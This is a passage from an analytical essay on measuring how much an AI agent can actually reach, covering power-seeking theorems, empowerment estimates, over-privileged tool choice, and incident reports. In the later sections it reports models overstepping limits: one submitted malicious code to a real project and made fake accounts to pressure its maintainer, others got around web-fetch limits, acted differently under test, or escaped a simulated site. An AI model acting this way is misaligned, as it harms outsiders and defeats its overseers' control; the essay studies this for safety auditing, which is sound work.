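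Suppose that every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and that the agent must move to an end state and stay there. With one end state within reach, it gets 1/2 on average. With two, it can pick the better one and gets 2/3, and with three it gets 3/4. In general, the chance that all k rewards are below x is xᵏ, so the expected value of the best is

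∫₀¹ (1 − xᵏ) dx = k/(k + 1)

POWER depends heavily on D. If D contains only a goal for which being switched off is ideal, the switched-off state has the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore prove a result that doesn't depend on a particular D. State s has at least as many options as state s′ if we can swap the names of some pairs of states so that every useful course the agent could take from s′ becomes one it could take from s. State s then has at least as much POWER as s′ *for most reward functions*.

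"Most" here refers to a count over all the ways of reassigning a reward function's rewards to the states. By the theorem, for any reward function, s comes out ahead in at least as many of these versions as s′ does. A related theorem applies the same comparison to actions. Suppose the assistant can either stop now or carry on, and that carrying on lets it choose between two end states, "order placed" and "mail sent". If the three end states have the rewards 3, 2 and 1 in some order, there are six versions. Stopping is best in the two versions where "stopped" has the 3, and carrying on is best in the other four. If carrying on instead gave a choice of a thousand end states, and all the rewards were different, stopping would be best in only one version in 1,001.

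Turner and colleagues conclude that agents that maximize their long-run average reward tend to avoid shutdown. They illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. If we keep the game's rules but replace its scoring, avoiding the ghosts is still optimal under most reward functions, because death leads to a single "game over" state and staying alive leads to thousands of others.

More POWER is not always worth seeking, though. In one of their examples, an agent chooses between a state with a POWER of 3/4 and one with a POWER of 2/3, and going to the state with more POWER is optimal for only a third of goals. That state offers only one end state that the other lacks, so going there is a detour for most goals.

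POWER can also include outcomes that an agent would never find. Some choice of lottery ticket wins, but we wouldn't say you have the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues describe a state with 10 to the power of ten billion actions, only two of which lead to two of the five end states. They propose replacing V\* with the reward from the best policy the agent knows. With uniformly distributed rewards, an agent that acts at random in this environment then scores 1/2, one that can find three of the five end states scores 3/4, and one that can find all five scores 5/6. Choosing between V\* and this replacement is the same as choosing whether to count all strategies or only those a particular model can find.

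### What the theorems predict

These theorems concern optimal policies. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal and that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI agents will seek power. Turner has since argued that trained policies don't have reward as their goal, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) applies this warning to the theorems. Training uses rewards to adjust a model, which may end up with a different goal or no particular goal.

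Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* removes the requirement of optimality. It shows the same tendency in many decision-making methods, provided that the methods are retargetable, meaning that changing a setting, such as the goal, can redirect the choice towards other outcomes. The result is still about most settings, so we can't infer from it which setting a given model has.

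Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that facts about reassigned rewards are little help in predicting how any agent will behave. Suppose you value helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a possible set of values, but it doesn't follow that you could easily have had them. If we add blackmail and murder to the options, most reassignments favour a crime, yet you are no more likely to commit one. Developers also choose their training goals, so the reassignments are not equally likely, as Turner and colleagues accept in a footnote.

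In another of Thorstad's arguments, developers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states where the agent does harmless things such as counting sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there, which would be an easy solution to the danger. The natural reply is that a sophisticated agent would value all those states about equally. But then, as with the two paper shops, the number of states no longer supports any conclusion, including the one about shutdown.

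I find this convincing as an objection to predicting a trained model's behaviour from the theorems alone. It is a much weaker objection to POWER as a measure of reach, because a measure of what an agent could do needn't predict what it will do. Averaging over goals even makes some sense for the office assistant, since a prompt injection can replace its goal with one that nobody at the firm chose. POWER can also handle near-copies if D gives similar outcomes similar rewards, though somebody still has to decide which outcomes are similar. If paper from shop A always has the same reward as paper from shop B, being able to order from both is worth no more than being able to order from one.

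Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions, by any measure of this kind, predicts what an agent will choose unless we know something about its goals. The proof compares the power to rule out an outcome with the power to make one more likely. Suppose the office will get one of four coffee machines, chosen at random. Agent A can remove one machine from the list, which leaves the others with a chance of 1/3 each. Agent B can raise one machine's chance to 1/2, which leaves the others with 1/6 each.

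| Goal | Agent A gets | Agent B gets |
|---|---|---|
| Three machines are worth 1, one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One machine is worth 1, three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Independent uniform rewards | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Agent A's position is better for someone who is easy to please, and agent B's is better for someone who is hard to please. With uniform rewards the two agents tie, but any D that favours one type of goal breaks the tie.

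The disagreement disappears for an agent with absolute power, meaning one that could bring about any outcome for certain, because it would be in the best possible position for every goal. Tarsney expects instrumental arguments about power to predict more for agents with a good chance of getting close to absolute power. But one agent's absolute power needn't reduce anyone else's. In one of Tarsney's examples, friends order a pizza together, and each is so deferential that the others would accept whatever anyone suggested, so every one of them has absolute power over the toppings.

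### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure in 2005 that needs no goals at all. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, define the empowerment of a state as

max over p(a) of I(S′; A) = max over p(a) of [ H(S′) − H(S′ | A) ]

A is the agent's action, or a sequence of n actions, S′ is the state that follows, and p(a) is the probability with which the agent picks each action. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(S′) is our uncertainty about the next state before we learn the action, and H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The difference is the information that the action carries about the next state. Engineers call its maximum over all choices of p(a) the channel capacity, because it is also the most information that a sender can get through a noisy channel. Empowerment treats the agent as the sender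 and its surroundings as the channel.

Jung and colleagues explain with an example why the maximum matters. An agent has 100 actions, of which 99 lead to state 1 and one leads to state 2. If it uses all of them equally often, state 2 follows 1% of the time, and the information is

−0.99 ln 0.99 − 0.01 ln 0.01 ≈ 0.056 nats

which they give as roughly 0.05. A nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms, and one bit is 0.69 nats. If the agent instead picks the unusual action half the time, the information rises to ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Empowerment takes this higher figure, so it correctly shows that the agent has two distinct choices. An average over an agent's ordinary behaviour could make the one call that matters almost invisible.

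When each action always has the same result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of reachable states. When results depend on chance, it is the logarithm of an *effective* number of states. Suppose the assistant can place one order or none, and we record only whether the money is gone. If orders always go through, its empowerment is 1 bit. If a shop, the bank or a colleague stops 10% of orders, its empowerment falls to 0.76 bits, which corresponds to 1.7 distinct outcomes. If they stop half, it falls to 0.32 bits.

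Empowerment also excludes outcomes that would happen anyway, such as a rent payment that the assistant can't affect. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) contrasts empowerment with relative reachability and attainable utility preservation, two measures that don't depend on how much a bystander's actions contribute. When someone loses influence over a state that other people still bring about, the state stays accessible to them, but empowerment reflects the loss.

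Jung and colleagues illustrate empowerment by calculating it for a simulated taxi on a grid of 25 squares. In the states they plot, the effective number of states the taxi can reach within three steps ranges from about 5 to about 16. This number is low in the corners, high in the middle, and higher near a waiting passenger. Picking someone up gives the taxi another way to affect the world, so empowerment rises there even though nobody programmed the taxi to value passengers.

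As originally defined, empowerment covers only the influence that the agent can sense, which is awkward for someone auditing an AI agent. If the assistant's email causes a colleague to lose access to an account and the assistant never hears about it, the effect doesn't count. An auditor should therefore define S′ by what happened in the firm, not by what the agent observed.

The choice of n also causes problems. Turner and colleagues give an example in which empowerment depends on whether n is odd or even, so it never settles on a long-run value. They also describe two states that have equal empowerment for every n, although one gives the agent more control over intermediate states. They note that considering whole paths instead of final states might fix this.

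Long horizons also require much more computation. An agent with six possible actions has 216 possible three-step sequences but about 3.7 quadrillion twenty-step sequences, and the standard algorithm's running time grows with the square of the number of sequences. For a language-model agent, researchers can only estimate empowerment.

### The three measures on one case

Suppose an agent can reach any of k separate end states with certainty in one step. The count of reachable outcomes is k, and empowerment is log₂ k bits. With independent uniform rewards and a discount rate near 1, POWER is k/(k + 1).

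| k | Count | Empowerment (bits) | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.58 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 9 | 3.17 | 0.90 |

Here, a larger set never scores lower on any of the measures. The same is true whenever an agent gains possible calls, loses none, and nothing else changes. The choice of measure may not matter much if we only need to know whether a new tool has added to an agent's reach.

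The measures differ in how much they rise with each added option. Going from three end states to nine triples the count, doubles empowerment and raises POWER by a fifth, so "this agent is twice as powerful" is meaningful only if the measure is named. An agent with no choice has an empowerment of 0 but a POWER of 0.5, because a random outcome is worth 0.5 on average.

The level of detail also affects empowerment more than POWER. The assistant's twenty orders had 21 possible outcomes under a coarse description and 10⁶⁰ under a detailed one. If we treat these as end states that the assistant can choose with certainty, empowerment rises from 4.4 bits to 199, while POWER rises from 0.95 to almost exactly 1. However, POWER hardly distinguishes between agents that already have many options.

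When outcomes depend on chance, the measures can rank agents differently. In the coffee machine example, each of the two agents can end up with any of four machines, so their counts are equal, and both have a POWER of 0.6. But the agent that can strike a machine off the list has an empowerment of 0.42 bits, exactly twice the 0.21 bits of the agent that can make one likelier. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) checked POWER, empowerment and a dominance ordering against the same list of requirements and found none of them satisfactory alone. POWER depends on assumptions about goals, and the dominance ordering leaves some pairs unranked.

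### Weighting outcomes by harm

None of these numbers depends on which outcomes matter. Suppose the assistant can reach nine harmless end states and then becomes able to reach one more end state. The count goes from 9 to 10, empowerment from 3.17 to 3.32 bits, and POWER from 0.90 to 0.91. These changes are the same whether the new outcome is a delivery of green paper or the loss of all the firm's records. With 599 initial outcomes, as in *AuthorityLens*, one more adds 0.002 bits of empowerment.

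*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) makes this indifference an explicit axiom, called neutrality, in its measure of the human power that AI systems should preserve. The measure rates a person's ability to achieve each goal they might have from 0 to 1, then adds up the squares of these ratings. (An earlier measure of the same kind, in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), uses a logarithm so that power is measured in bits.) Squaring rewards reliability, since one certain goal scores 1 and two goals at 50% score only 0.5 together. Under neutrality, swapping the ratings of two goals doesn't change the total. That is sensible when the aim is to protect people's choices without judging their goals. But an assistant that can certainly order paper and has a 50% chance of emptying the bank account would score the same 1.25 as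 one with these chances reversed.

To measure danger, we can give each outcome x a harm h(x) and look for the strategy that does the most damage:

danger = max over σ of E[ h | σ ] − E[ h | no calls ]

This is the earlier formula for an agent's effect on an outcome, with expected harm in place of probability. The first term is close to POWER for the single goal of doing as much harm as possible. If the nine end states cost the firm at most 100 euros each and the tenth costs 5,000, the tenth raises the agent's danger from 100 to 5,000. A thousand near-identical ways to lose the same 5,000 euros would not raise it further, so the measure avoids the main defect of counting.

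However, an average can understate the importance of a rare disaster. A 0.5% chance of losing 5,000 euros adds only 25 euros to the expected harm, but if such a loss would close the firm, its weight should be far more than 5,000. The formula also counts only the worst strategy, so two agents can be rated equally dangerous even if one has many more ways to do moderate damage. A firm could partly deal with this by calculating separate figures for money, privacy and legal commitments, but then one agent may be worse on money and another on privacy.

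Combining such figures requires weights, and people will disagree about them. Suppose one configuration of the assistant can waste 2,000 euros and another can send the salary list to everyone in the firm. The managers might put the harm of the leak at 1,000 euros and the staff at 20,000, so they would disagree about which configuration is more dangerous. The firm that deploys the agent knows its own business best, but some of the harm falls on colleagues, customers and strangers who receive the assistant's mail, and they usually have no say in the settings.

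One way to handle this is to calculate the danger under every set of weights that the affected people can reasonably defend, and to call one configuration more dangerous than another only if its danger is greater under all of them. This is close to Jones and Sugden's use of every preference a reasonable person might have. It would settle many comparisons, such as whether an assistant is more dangerous without a monthly spending cap than with one. It wouldn't settle whether wasted money is worse than a leaked salary list, because somebody has to decide whose weights count.

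## Estimating reach from what agents do

All the measures in the previous section require knowing how the world responds to each tool call, and nobody knows that for a real office. The firm can instead run the assistant and record what happens. If the assistant spends 2,000 euros in a realistic test, it can reach that outcome regardless of the limit in its settings, but a test in which it doesn't spend the money is much weaker evidence that it can't.

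### What a test can show

A test gives a lower bound on reach, a set of outcomes that somebody has seen the agent bring about. It fits inside the other sets like this:

seen in tests ⊆ within this model's ability ⊆ reachable by some strategy ⊆ proved upper bound

Even the first step can fail if the test is unrealistic. For example, if a simulated colleague signs everything, the agent can get a contract signed that a real colleague would refuse to sign.

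More tests can add outcomes to the set on the left, but they can't show that an outcome is missing from the sets further right. If an outcome has probability p in each run, the chance that n independent runs all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. After 100 runs without the outcome, p could still be about 3%, because 0.97¹⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05, and statisticians usually reject a value only if it would make the result rarer than that. At that rate, a company with 1,000 such assistants, each doing one run a day, could see the outcome about 30 times a day. As a rule of thumb, p could still be as high as 3/n after n runs without the outcome, so lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 such runs.

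These figures apply only to the tasks and instructions in the test. Whether an outcome belongs to the reachable set depends on the best strategy for reaching it, but a test samples only the strategies the model happens to use. An attacker who plants an instruction in the mailbox can try many wordings and keep the one that works.

How often an agent does something may also differ between tests and real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how OpenAI's agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in the two settings. All six models did worse in the safety tests than in comparable real situations. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and correct and incorrect descriptions shifted the results in opposite directions. A firm therefore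 can't assume that a failure rate measured in a test will be the same in real use.

Even finding out what agents have already done is hard. In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had left out some transcripts that also involved internet access, and that one of these contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other cases as severe.

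### Empowerment from recorded runs

A test with a fixed list of outcomes misses any outcome that isn't on the list. Empowerment, the information that an agent's actions carry about later states, can be measured without such a list. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) presents EELMA, a method for estimating empowerment from recordings of agents at work.

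From each recording, EELMA takes triples: what the agent observed at one moment, what it did, and what it observed some steps later. The number of steps is random, and small numbers are likelier than large ones. The agents have goals while they work, because that produces varied behaviour, but EELMA receives neither the goals nor any score for reaching them. It estimates

effective empowerment = average of log₂ [ P(s\* | s, a) / P(s\* | s) ]

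where s is the present state, a is the agent's action and s\* is the later state. P(s\* | s) is the chance of the later state given how this agent usually acts in s, and P(s\* | s, a) is the chance once we know the action. If the action makes no difference, as with rent that leaves the account anyway, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0.

Suppose the assistant is on a shop's checkout page. An order confirmation follows in 20% of all cases like this, but in 80% of the cases where the assistant has just pressed "buy". The ratio is 4, so a confirmation after pressing "buy" contributes 2 bits.

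In a small game, we could find these probabilities by counting. Counting fails with text, because two mails that report the same delay in different words would count as two states. EELMA therefore turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and trains two scoring functions on the lists. Each function has to pick out the observation that really followed from a batch in which the others come from different recordings. One function works from the present observation alone, and the other also receives the action. After enough training, they approximate

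score without the action ≈ log₂ [ P(o\* | o) / P(o\*) ]

score with the action ≈ log₂ [ P(o\* | o, a) / P(o\*) ]

where o and o\* are the texts that the agent observes in the two states, and P(o\*) is how common the later text is across all recordings. If order confirmations make up 1% of all later observations, the scores in the checkout example are log₂ 20, or 4.3, and log₂ 80, or 6.3. Subtracting one from the other gives 2 bits again, and the 1% cancels out. EELMA's estimate is the average of this difference over all the triples.

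The scores also contain errors, which are guaranteed to cancel only with ideal training and very large batches. EELMA's estimate of the average for an action is sometimes negative, although the exact average can't be. The estimate can also be too high, so it isn't a guaranteed lower bound.

Effective empowerment depends on the mix of actions the agent actually uses, whereas ordinary empowerment assumes the most informative mix. If the office assistant has never written to the payroll clerk, the recordings don't show what would happen if it did, so that option adds nothing to the estimate. EELMA therefore measures much less than effective authority, because it counts only the options an agent uses and not all the options it has.

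### Games, websites and customer service

Song and colleagues first checked EELMA on two games for which they could also get the values by counting. In one, an agent moves around a grid of 25 squares with boxes in the way. The other is the Tower of Hanoi, with four disks on three rods. EELMA ranked the states in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation between 0.80 and 0.94 (1 means identical orders and about 0 means unrelated ones). An agent shut in by fixed boxes scored lowest, one with a way out scored higher, and one that could push the boxes scored highest. When they varied the wording of the descriptions, the typical error in the grid game was 0.30 bits for counting and 0.05 for EELMA.

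The estimate also depended heavily on the agent in these games. When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason before acting, it fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in a grid game and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the puzzle, although the rules were the same. Adding boxes or disks widened the gap between what the agents used and the maximum the game allowed. A firm has far more possible states than either game, so an office assistant may well leave an even larger share of its options unused.

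Song and colleagues also ran a more realistic test, using four models on WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites. On its code-hosting, forum and shop-administration sites, models with higher estimates also performed better, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. The shopping site showed no relationship, and they suggest that its tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigating the site. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was only 0.39. This was still higher than for simpler measures, such as the number of different pages an agent visits, which had correlations of at most 0.16. But a firm couldn't use the scores to compare assistants that work in different environments.

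The measure of performance in these correlations gives more credit for finishing quickly. The forum results look different if we consider only whether the agent finished:

| Model | Tasks completed | Average steps when successful | Effective empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 of 106 | 21 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o | 15 of 106 | 14 | 0.71 |
| o3 | 18 of 105 | 20 | 0.39 |

The model o3 completed the most tasks but has the lowest EELMA estimate, slightly below that of GPT-4o-mini, which completed less than a third as many. EELMA gives more weight to the near future, so it probably gives higher estimates to agents that get results in a few steps. For someone assessing the risk of a serious loss, whether an agent can cause it matters more than how many steps it takes.

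A theorem links empowerment to average reward, but one of its assumptions is that every state has some chance of occurring from the starting state. Anyone measuring reach does not yet know whether that is true.

Song and colleagues also tested three sizes of the model Qwen2.5 on τ-bench, a customer service simulation in which agents call structured tools. On the airline tasks, the estimates were 0.59, 0.71 and 0.74 bits from the smallest model to the largest, the same order as their performance. On the retail tasks, the order was reversed. Three models would fall into the right order by chance one time in six, so the airline result is weak evidence by itself.

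### Equal permissions and unequal reach

In the experiment that bears most directly on effective authority, Song and colleagues removed WebArena's automatic login to the shop-administration site. The agent first had to explore the website, find a username and password on a hidden page, and type them in. It received no reward for logging in.

GPT-4o with a memory of its previous step logged in during 137 of 182 runs (75%) and took about 12 steps on average. GPT-4o-mini with the same memory failed in all 182 runs. GPT-4o without memory failed in all 20 runs, which is still consistent with a success rate as high as 14%. But memory clearly mattered, because if the true rate had been 75%, the chance of 20 failures in a row would have been less than one in a billion.

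All three agents had the same permissions. They could open the same pages and type into the same fields, but only one reached the administration panel, which gave it control over the shop.

The two failures probably have different causes. An agent without memory has trouble using a password it found on an earlier page, so it may have been unable to reach the panel with any strategy that uses only what it can observe. GPT-4o-mini had memory, and some sequence of calls would have worked, but the model didn't find it. An auditor who tested only GPT-4o-mini could have correctly reported that its chance of logging in was probably below 2%, but that figure would no longer have applied once the firm switched to GPT-4o.

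These models are far behind those of late 2026. GPT-4o came out in 2024 and completed only about 15% of the ordinary shop-administration tasks. The success rates are therefore no guide to how current agents would do on such a site, where they would probably log in much more often. The finding that agents with the same permissions can differ greatly in reach doesn't depend on which models are best.

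EELMA's estimates jumped at login, which suggests they could be used as an alarm. Averaged by run, typing a valid username or password scored 0.27 bits, and typing an invalid one scored −0.09. The difference was clear for passwords, but for usernames it could have been chance, partly because the agent typed only 22 invalid ones. It makes sense for the password to matter more, since an agent with a correct username still can't log in with a wrong password.

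### When the estimate goes wrong

In the retail tasks, all three models completed only 3% to 7% of the tasks, and the smaller ones often called tools that didn't exist or filled in the details wrongly. Each invalid call produced its own error message, so the action carried a lot of information about what the agent observed next. This raised the estimate, although nothing had changed for any customer. An agent could therefore score well by making many different kinds of invalid calls. Basing the later state on the shop's records instead of the agent's observations would avoid this, but someone would have to decide which records matter.

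The second problem occurred on the forum site. Qwen2.5-32B performed poorly there, but its estimate was close to those of GPT-4o-mini and o3. In 40% of its runs, it had left the simulated forum and gone to outside websites, including the real Reddit. Song and colleagues treat this as artificial inflation of the estimate because the visits didn't help with the task, which is fair if the aim is to measure capability. But the higher estimate is arguably right for effective authority, because the agent could reach the open web when its designers meant it to stay in a simulation.

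EELMA also doesn't capture an agent's indirect influence on what other agents believe, decide and do, as Song and colleagues acknowledge. This is a serious gap for the office assistant, which achieves most of its effects by writing to people. Suppose it sends a colleague a misleading summary, and a week later the colleague signs a contract because of it. The recording of the assistant ends when it sends the summary. Longer recordings that included the colleague's actions would help, but the firm would need many such cases to separate the summary's effect from everything else that happened that week.

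### Choosing broader tools than the task needs

An agent's tool preferences also affect how much of its reach it uses. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) studied this with eleven models and 544 simulated cases. In each case, the agent had a task and six tools, any of which could complete it. Three had narrow privileges, and three had broader ones, such as administrator rights. For a question about a calendar entry, for example, one tool might read only the calendar while another opened the whole workspace, including mail and files. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that the narrow tools were sufficient.

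The narrow tools returned temporary errors unrelated to permissions, such as a failed connection. Yang and colleagues counted a case as over-privileged if the agent used a broad tool within five turns while it still had a narrow one left to try. Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of cases. The rate was 65% for Qwen3-8B and 56% for Llama 3.1 8B, both small models, and below 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet.

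GPT-5.2 mostly used broad tools after narrow ones had failed. It chose a broad tool first in only 5 of the 544 cases, but switched to one after trying a single narrow tool in another 13 and after trying two in another 35. Counting only its first choices would have put the rate at 1% instead of 10%. Testing an agent only while every tool is working can therefore miss most of the cases in which it uses its broader rights.

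The errors were temporary and a third narrow tool was available, which weakens the case for switching to a broad tool after two failures. Among broad tools, the agents were generally most likely to pick those that used administrator rights or skipped a safety check, and least likely to pick those that affected more people or systems than the task required.

Training models to refuse harmful requests did little to reduce their use of broad tools. One such method cut a small Mistral model's score for harmful behaviour from 67% to 11%, but its use of broad tools fell only from 69% to 63%. A small Qwen model's use of broad tools rose from 50% to 61%. Written instructions to prefer narrow tools worked better, though less well after failures. Training on the choice between narrow and broad tools worked best, reducing Qwen3-8B's use of broad tools from 65% to 27% with little loss of general ability.

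The cases are simulated and short, with a neat division between narrow and broad tools that real software rarely has, so the rates are probably not a good forecast for any given office. None of these measures reduced the agents' reach, because all six tools were available throughout. If a narrow tool is enough for the job, a company can get a more reliable result by not giving the agent the broad one.

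### Unintended actions on real systems

In July 2026, some cybersecurity tests at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, affected people outside the tests. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute was testing seven models on simulated computer networks, where each agent had to find a protected piece of data. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes nine of the ten runs to Anthropic's own model, Mythos 5.

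| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes the worst case, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no real-world harm.

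Agents reached the outside through internet access that AISI had provided; none broke out of its closed environment. AISI intended to give agents the authority to download software, but the permission also let them write to anyone on the internet, so their effective authority depended on how strangers would respond. AISI had accepted this risk with earlier models and says it didn't revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved, so the permission stayed the same while agents became able to do more with it.

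The incident gives only a lower bound on reach. It shows that an agent in this configuration could contact strangers under false names and submit code to their projects. Getting the code accepted may also have been within reach, because one maintainer's refusal tells us little about how the next would respond. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

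The worst case occurred in one of Mythos 5's 43 runs, so fewer runs might have revealed nothing this serious. If the true probability is 1 in 43, a set of 20 runs would miss it 62% of the time. The runs were also not independent, since one agent left behind accounts and public messages that later agents found and used. Restarting an agent doesn't undo its changes to the world, so the later runs began with more in reach than the first.

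AISI warns that its conditions were unusual. The task was hard, and a mistake in the instructions sometimes made it look impossible to complete within the intended scope, though some agents went beyond that scope even when they had what they needed. Such conditions make an agent more likely to look for another route, but they don't create the route. With the missing filters on, however, some of the calls might have failed. The results therefore don't show how often a publicly available model would do the same, or whether it could.

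Asking a model questions can't replace testing what it does. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulation with seven models. Six of them frequently went ahead with the attack in situations where they said, when asked separately, that it would harm real people. The researchers excluded an eighth model, GPT-6 Astra, from this comparison because it recognized the simulation too often for them to trust the results. If newer models recognize simulations more often, these tests will become harder to interpret.

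Milder cases have occurred outside dedicated cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four groups, in which Claude ran commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that was supposed to require a token or a fee, or got around limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal.

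These cases involve different gaps between intended and effective authority. An agent that can submit web forms, like the office assistant, has permission to submit a sensitive one, and only the deployer's unstated intention rules it out. A firm could deal with this by making the intention a rule that a checkpoint enforces. The fetching tool already had a limit, but it covered fewer routes than its designers believed, so the firm would need to test the limit. In the four incidents that Anthropic found in its transcripts, even the description of the set-up was wrong. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet.

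Anthropic considers behaviour like that in the four incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That prediction seems reasonable for ordinary users, but it is less reassuring for an agent that reads mail from strangers, because one of them might send that instruction.

Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations after the October report, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). This protects outsiders without anyone having to predict what the model will try. It also makes the tests less informative, because evaluators can't observe what an agent could bring about on the live web. AISI hopes to keep some of the realism by controlling network access more finely.

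## Noticing that reach has changed while permissions have not

A test shows what an agent could do on the day of the test. By the following week, the office assistant's reach may have grown, although nobody has changed its four permissions. This can happen in at least four ways:

- A program that the assistant calls starts to behave differently. In August 2026, Alan Karp pointed out in Nicol's cap-talk thread that your authority changes if the object you call changes its behaviour, even though your permission is the same. Suppose the assistant submits suppliers' invoices to a bookkeeping website, which files them. If a new version of the site also pays every invoice under 500 euros, the assistant can now cause payments.
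- A credential turns up in data that the assistant may read. For example, a colleague replies to an old thread in the mailbox and includes the password for the firm's web hosting.
- Another agent gains access. The firm lets its accounting agent change salary payments, and the assistant can write to the accounting agent. If the link between them is strong enough, the assistant's effective autonomy, as Parisel defines it, now includes changing salaries.
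- A stronger model replaces the old one. In the website experiment described earlier, GPT-4o found a hidden password and logged in, while GPT-4o-mini never did.

Someone who reviews the assistant's permissions would notice none of these changes, because the list still has the same four entries. A review of every agent in the firm would show the salary permission, but under the accounting agent. The new model also appears in the firm's settings, though not among the permissions. The other two changes do not appear in the settings at all.

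Whether the reachable set has grown depends on how we define it. Possible reach includes any outcome that other people's actions could make possible. The hosting account was already within possible reach because a colleague could always have sent the password, so only the probability of getting into it has risen. A stronger model enlarges the reachable set only if we define it as the outcomes that the model in use can find a way to bring about.

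### Updating the closure

If someone adds a tool or a rule, the firm can work out the consequences without starting again. Let C be the present closure and (S, T) the new rule. Spera proves that

if S ⊆ C, the new closure is cl(C ∪ T)

otherwise, it is still C

A new rule therefore expands an agent's reach only if all its prerequisites are already reachable. We can treat a new tool as a rule with no prerequisites, so it always applies.

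The assistant's closure had seven members, leaving aside the colleague who might raise its order limit. Suppose the firm adds a calendar tool in March and a contract-signing tool in April, and that somebody writes down four more rules:

6. nothing → calendar
7. calendar + signed contract → room hire on account
8. nothing → signing tool
9. signing tool + mailbox → signed contract

Rule 7 holds because a conference centre treats calendar invitations from a firm with a signed contract as bookings and bills the firm later. Rule 9 holds because the signing service confirms each signature through a link it sends to the mailbox.

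| Rule added | Prerequisites reachable? | New in the closure | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (March) | yes, it has none | calendar | 8 |
| 7 (March) | no | nothing | 8 |
| 8 (April) | yes, it has none | signing tool | 9 |
| 9 (April) | yes | signed contract, room hire on account | 11 |

The room hire appears in April through a rule from March, so the firm must keep rule 7 on the list even though the rule had no effect at first. An administrator who considered only the signing tool's own rules would find the contracts but miss the room hire. The firm can run the same calculation before installing a tool and reject the tool if a forbidden outcome appears.

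One new rule can enlarge the closure by any amount, because its result may be the last input that many older rules need. Spera's bound on "acquisition distance" is true but doesn't limit this growth. A goal's acquisition distance is the smallest number of capabilities we would have to give the agent for it to reach the goal, and Spera states that a single change to the rules can alter this distance by at most the number of results in the rule. But the definition lets us give the agent the goal itself, so the distance is never more than 1, however much the closure grows.

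Removing a rule takes more work. If the firm deletes the saved payment card from the shop account, it can't just cross large orders off the list, because the colleague who raises the limit may still make them possible. Spera instead recomputes the whole closure, which is fast enough that a firm could do it after every change and compare the new list with the old one.

All of this reveals the consequences of a change only after someone has recorded the change. For the bookkeeping website, someone would have to learn about the new version and add a rule from "web forms" to "payments under 500 euros". Parisel advises firms to recompute the influence graph whenever permissions, resources or approval steps change, but a new model or a website's new behaviour may involve none of these.

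### Comparing two versions of a policy

Changes to permissions are easier to detect, because the firm has both versions in writing. But reading the edited lines isn't enough, since rules can override each other and an edit to one can affect requests it doesn't mention. In *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies*, Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues (2005) describe someone who finds their company's sensitive information on a public web page and notifies an administrator, who quickly changes the policy. The information disappears from the page, but nobody knows what else the edit changed.

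Their program, Margrave, works on policies that answer each request with "permit", "deny" or "not applicable". A request consists of attributes, such as the person's role, the action and the resource. Margrave finds

changed = { q : old(q) ≠ new(q) }

where q is a request and old(q) and new(q) are the two policies' answers to it.

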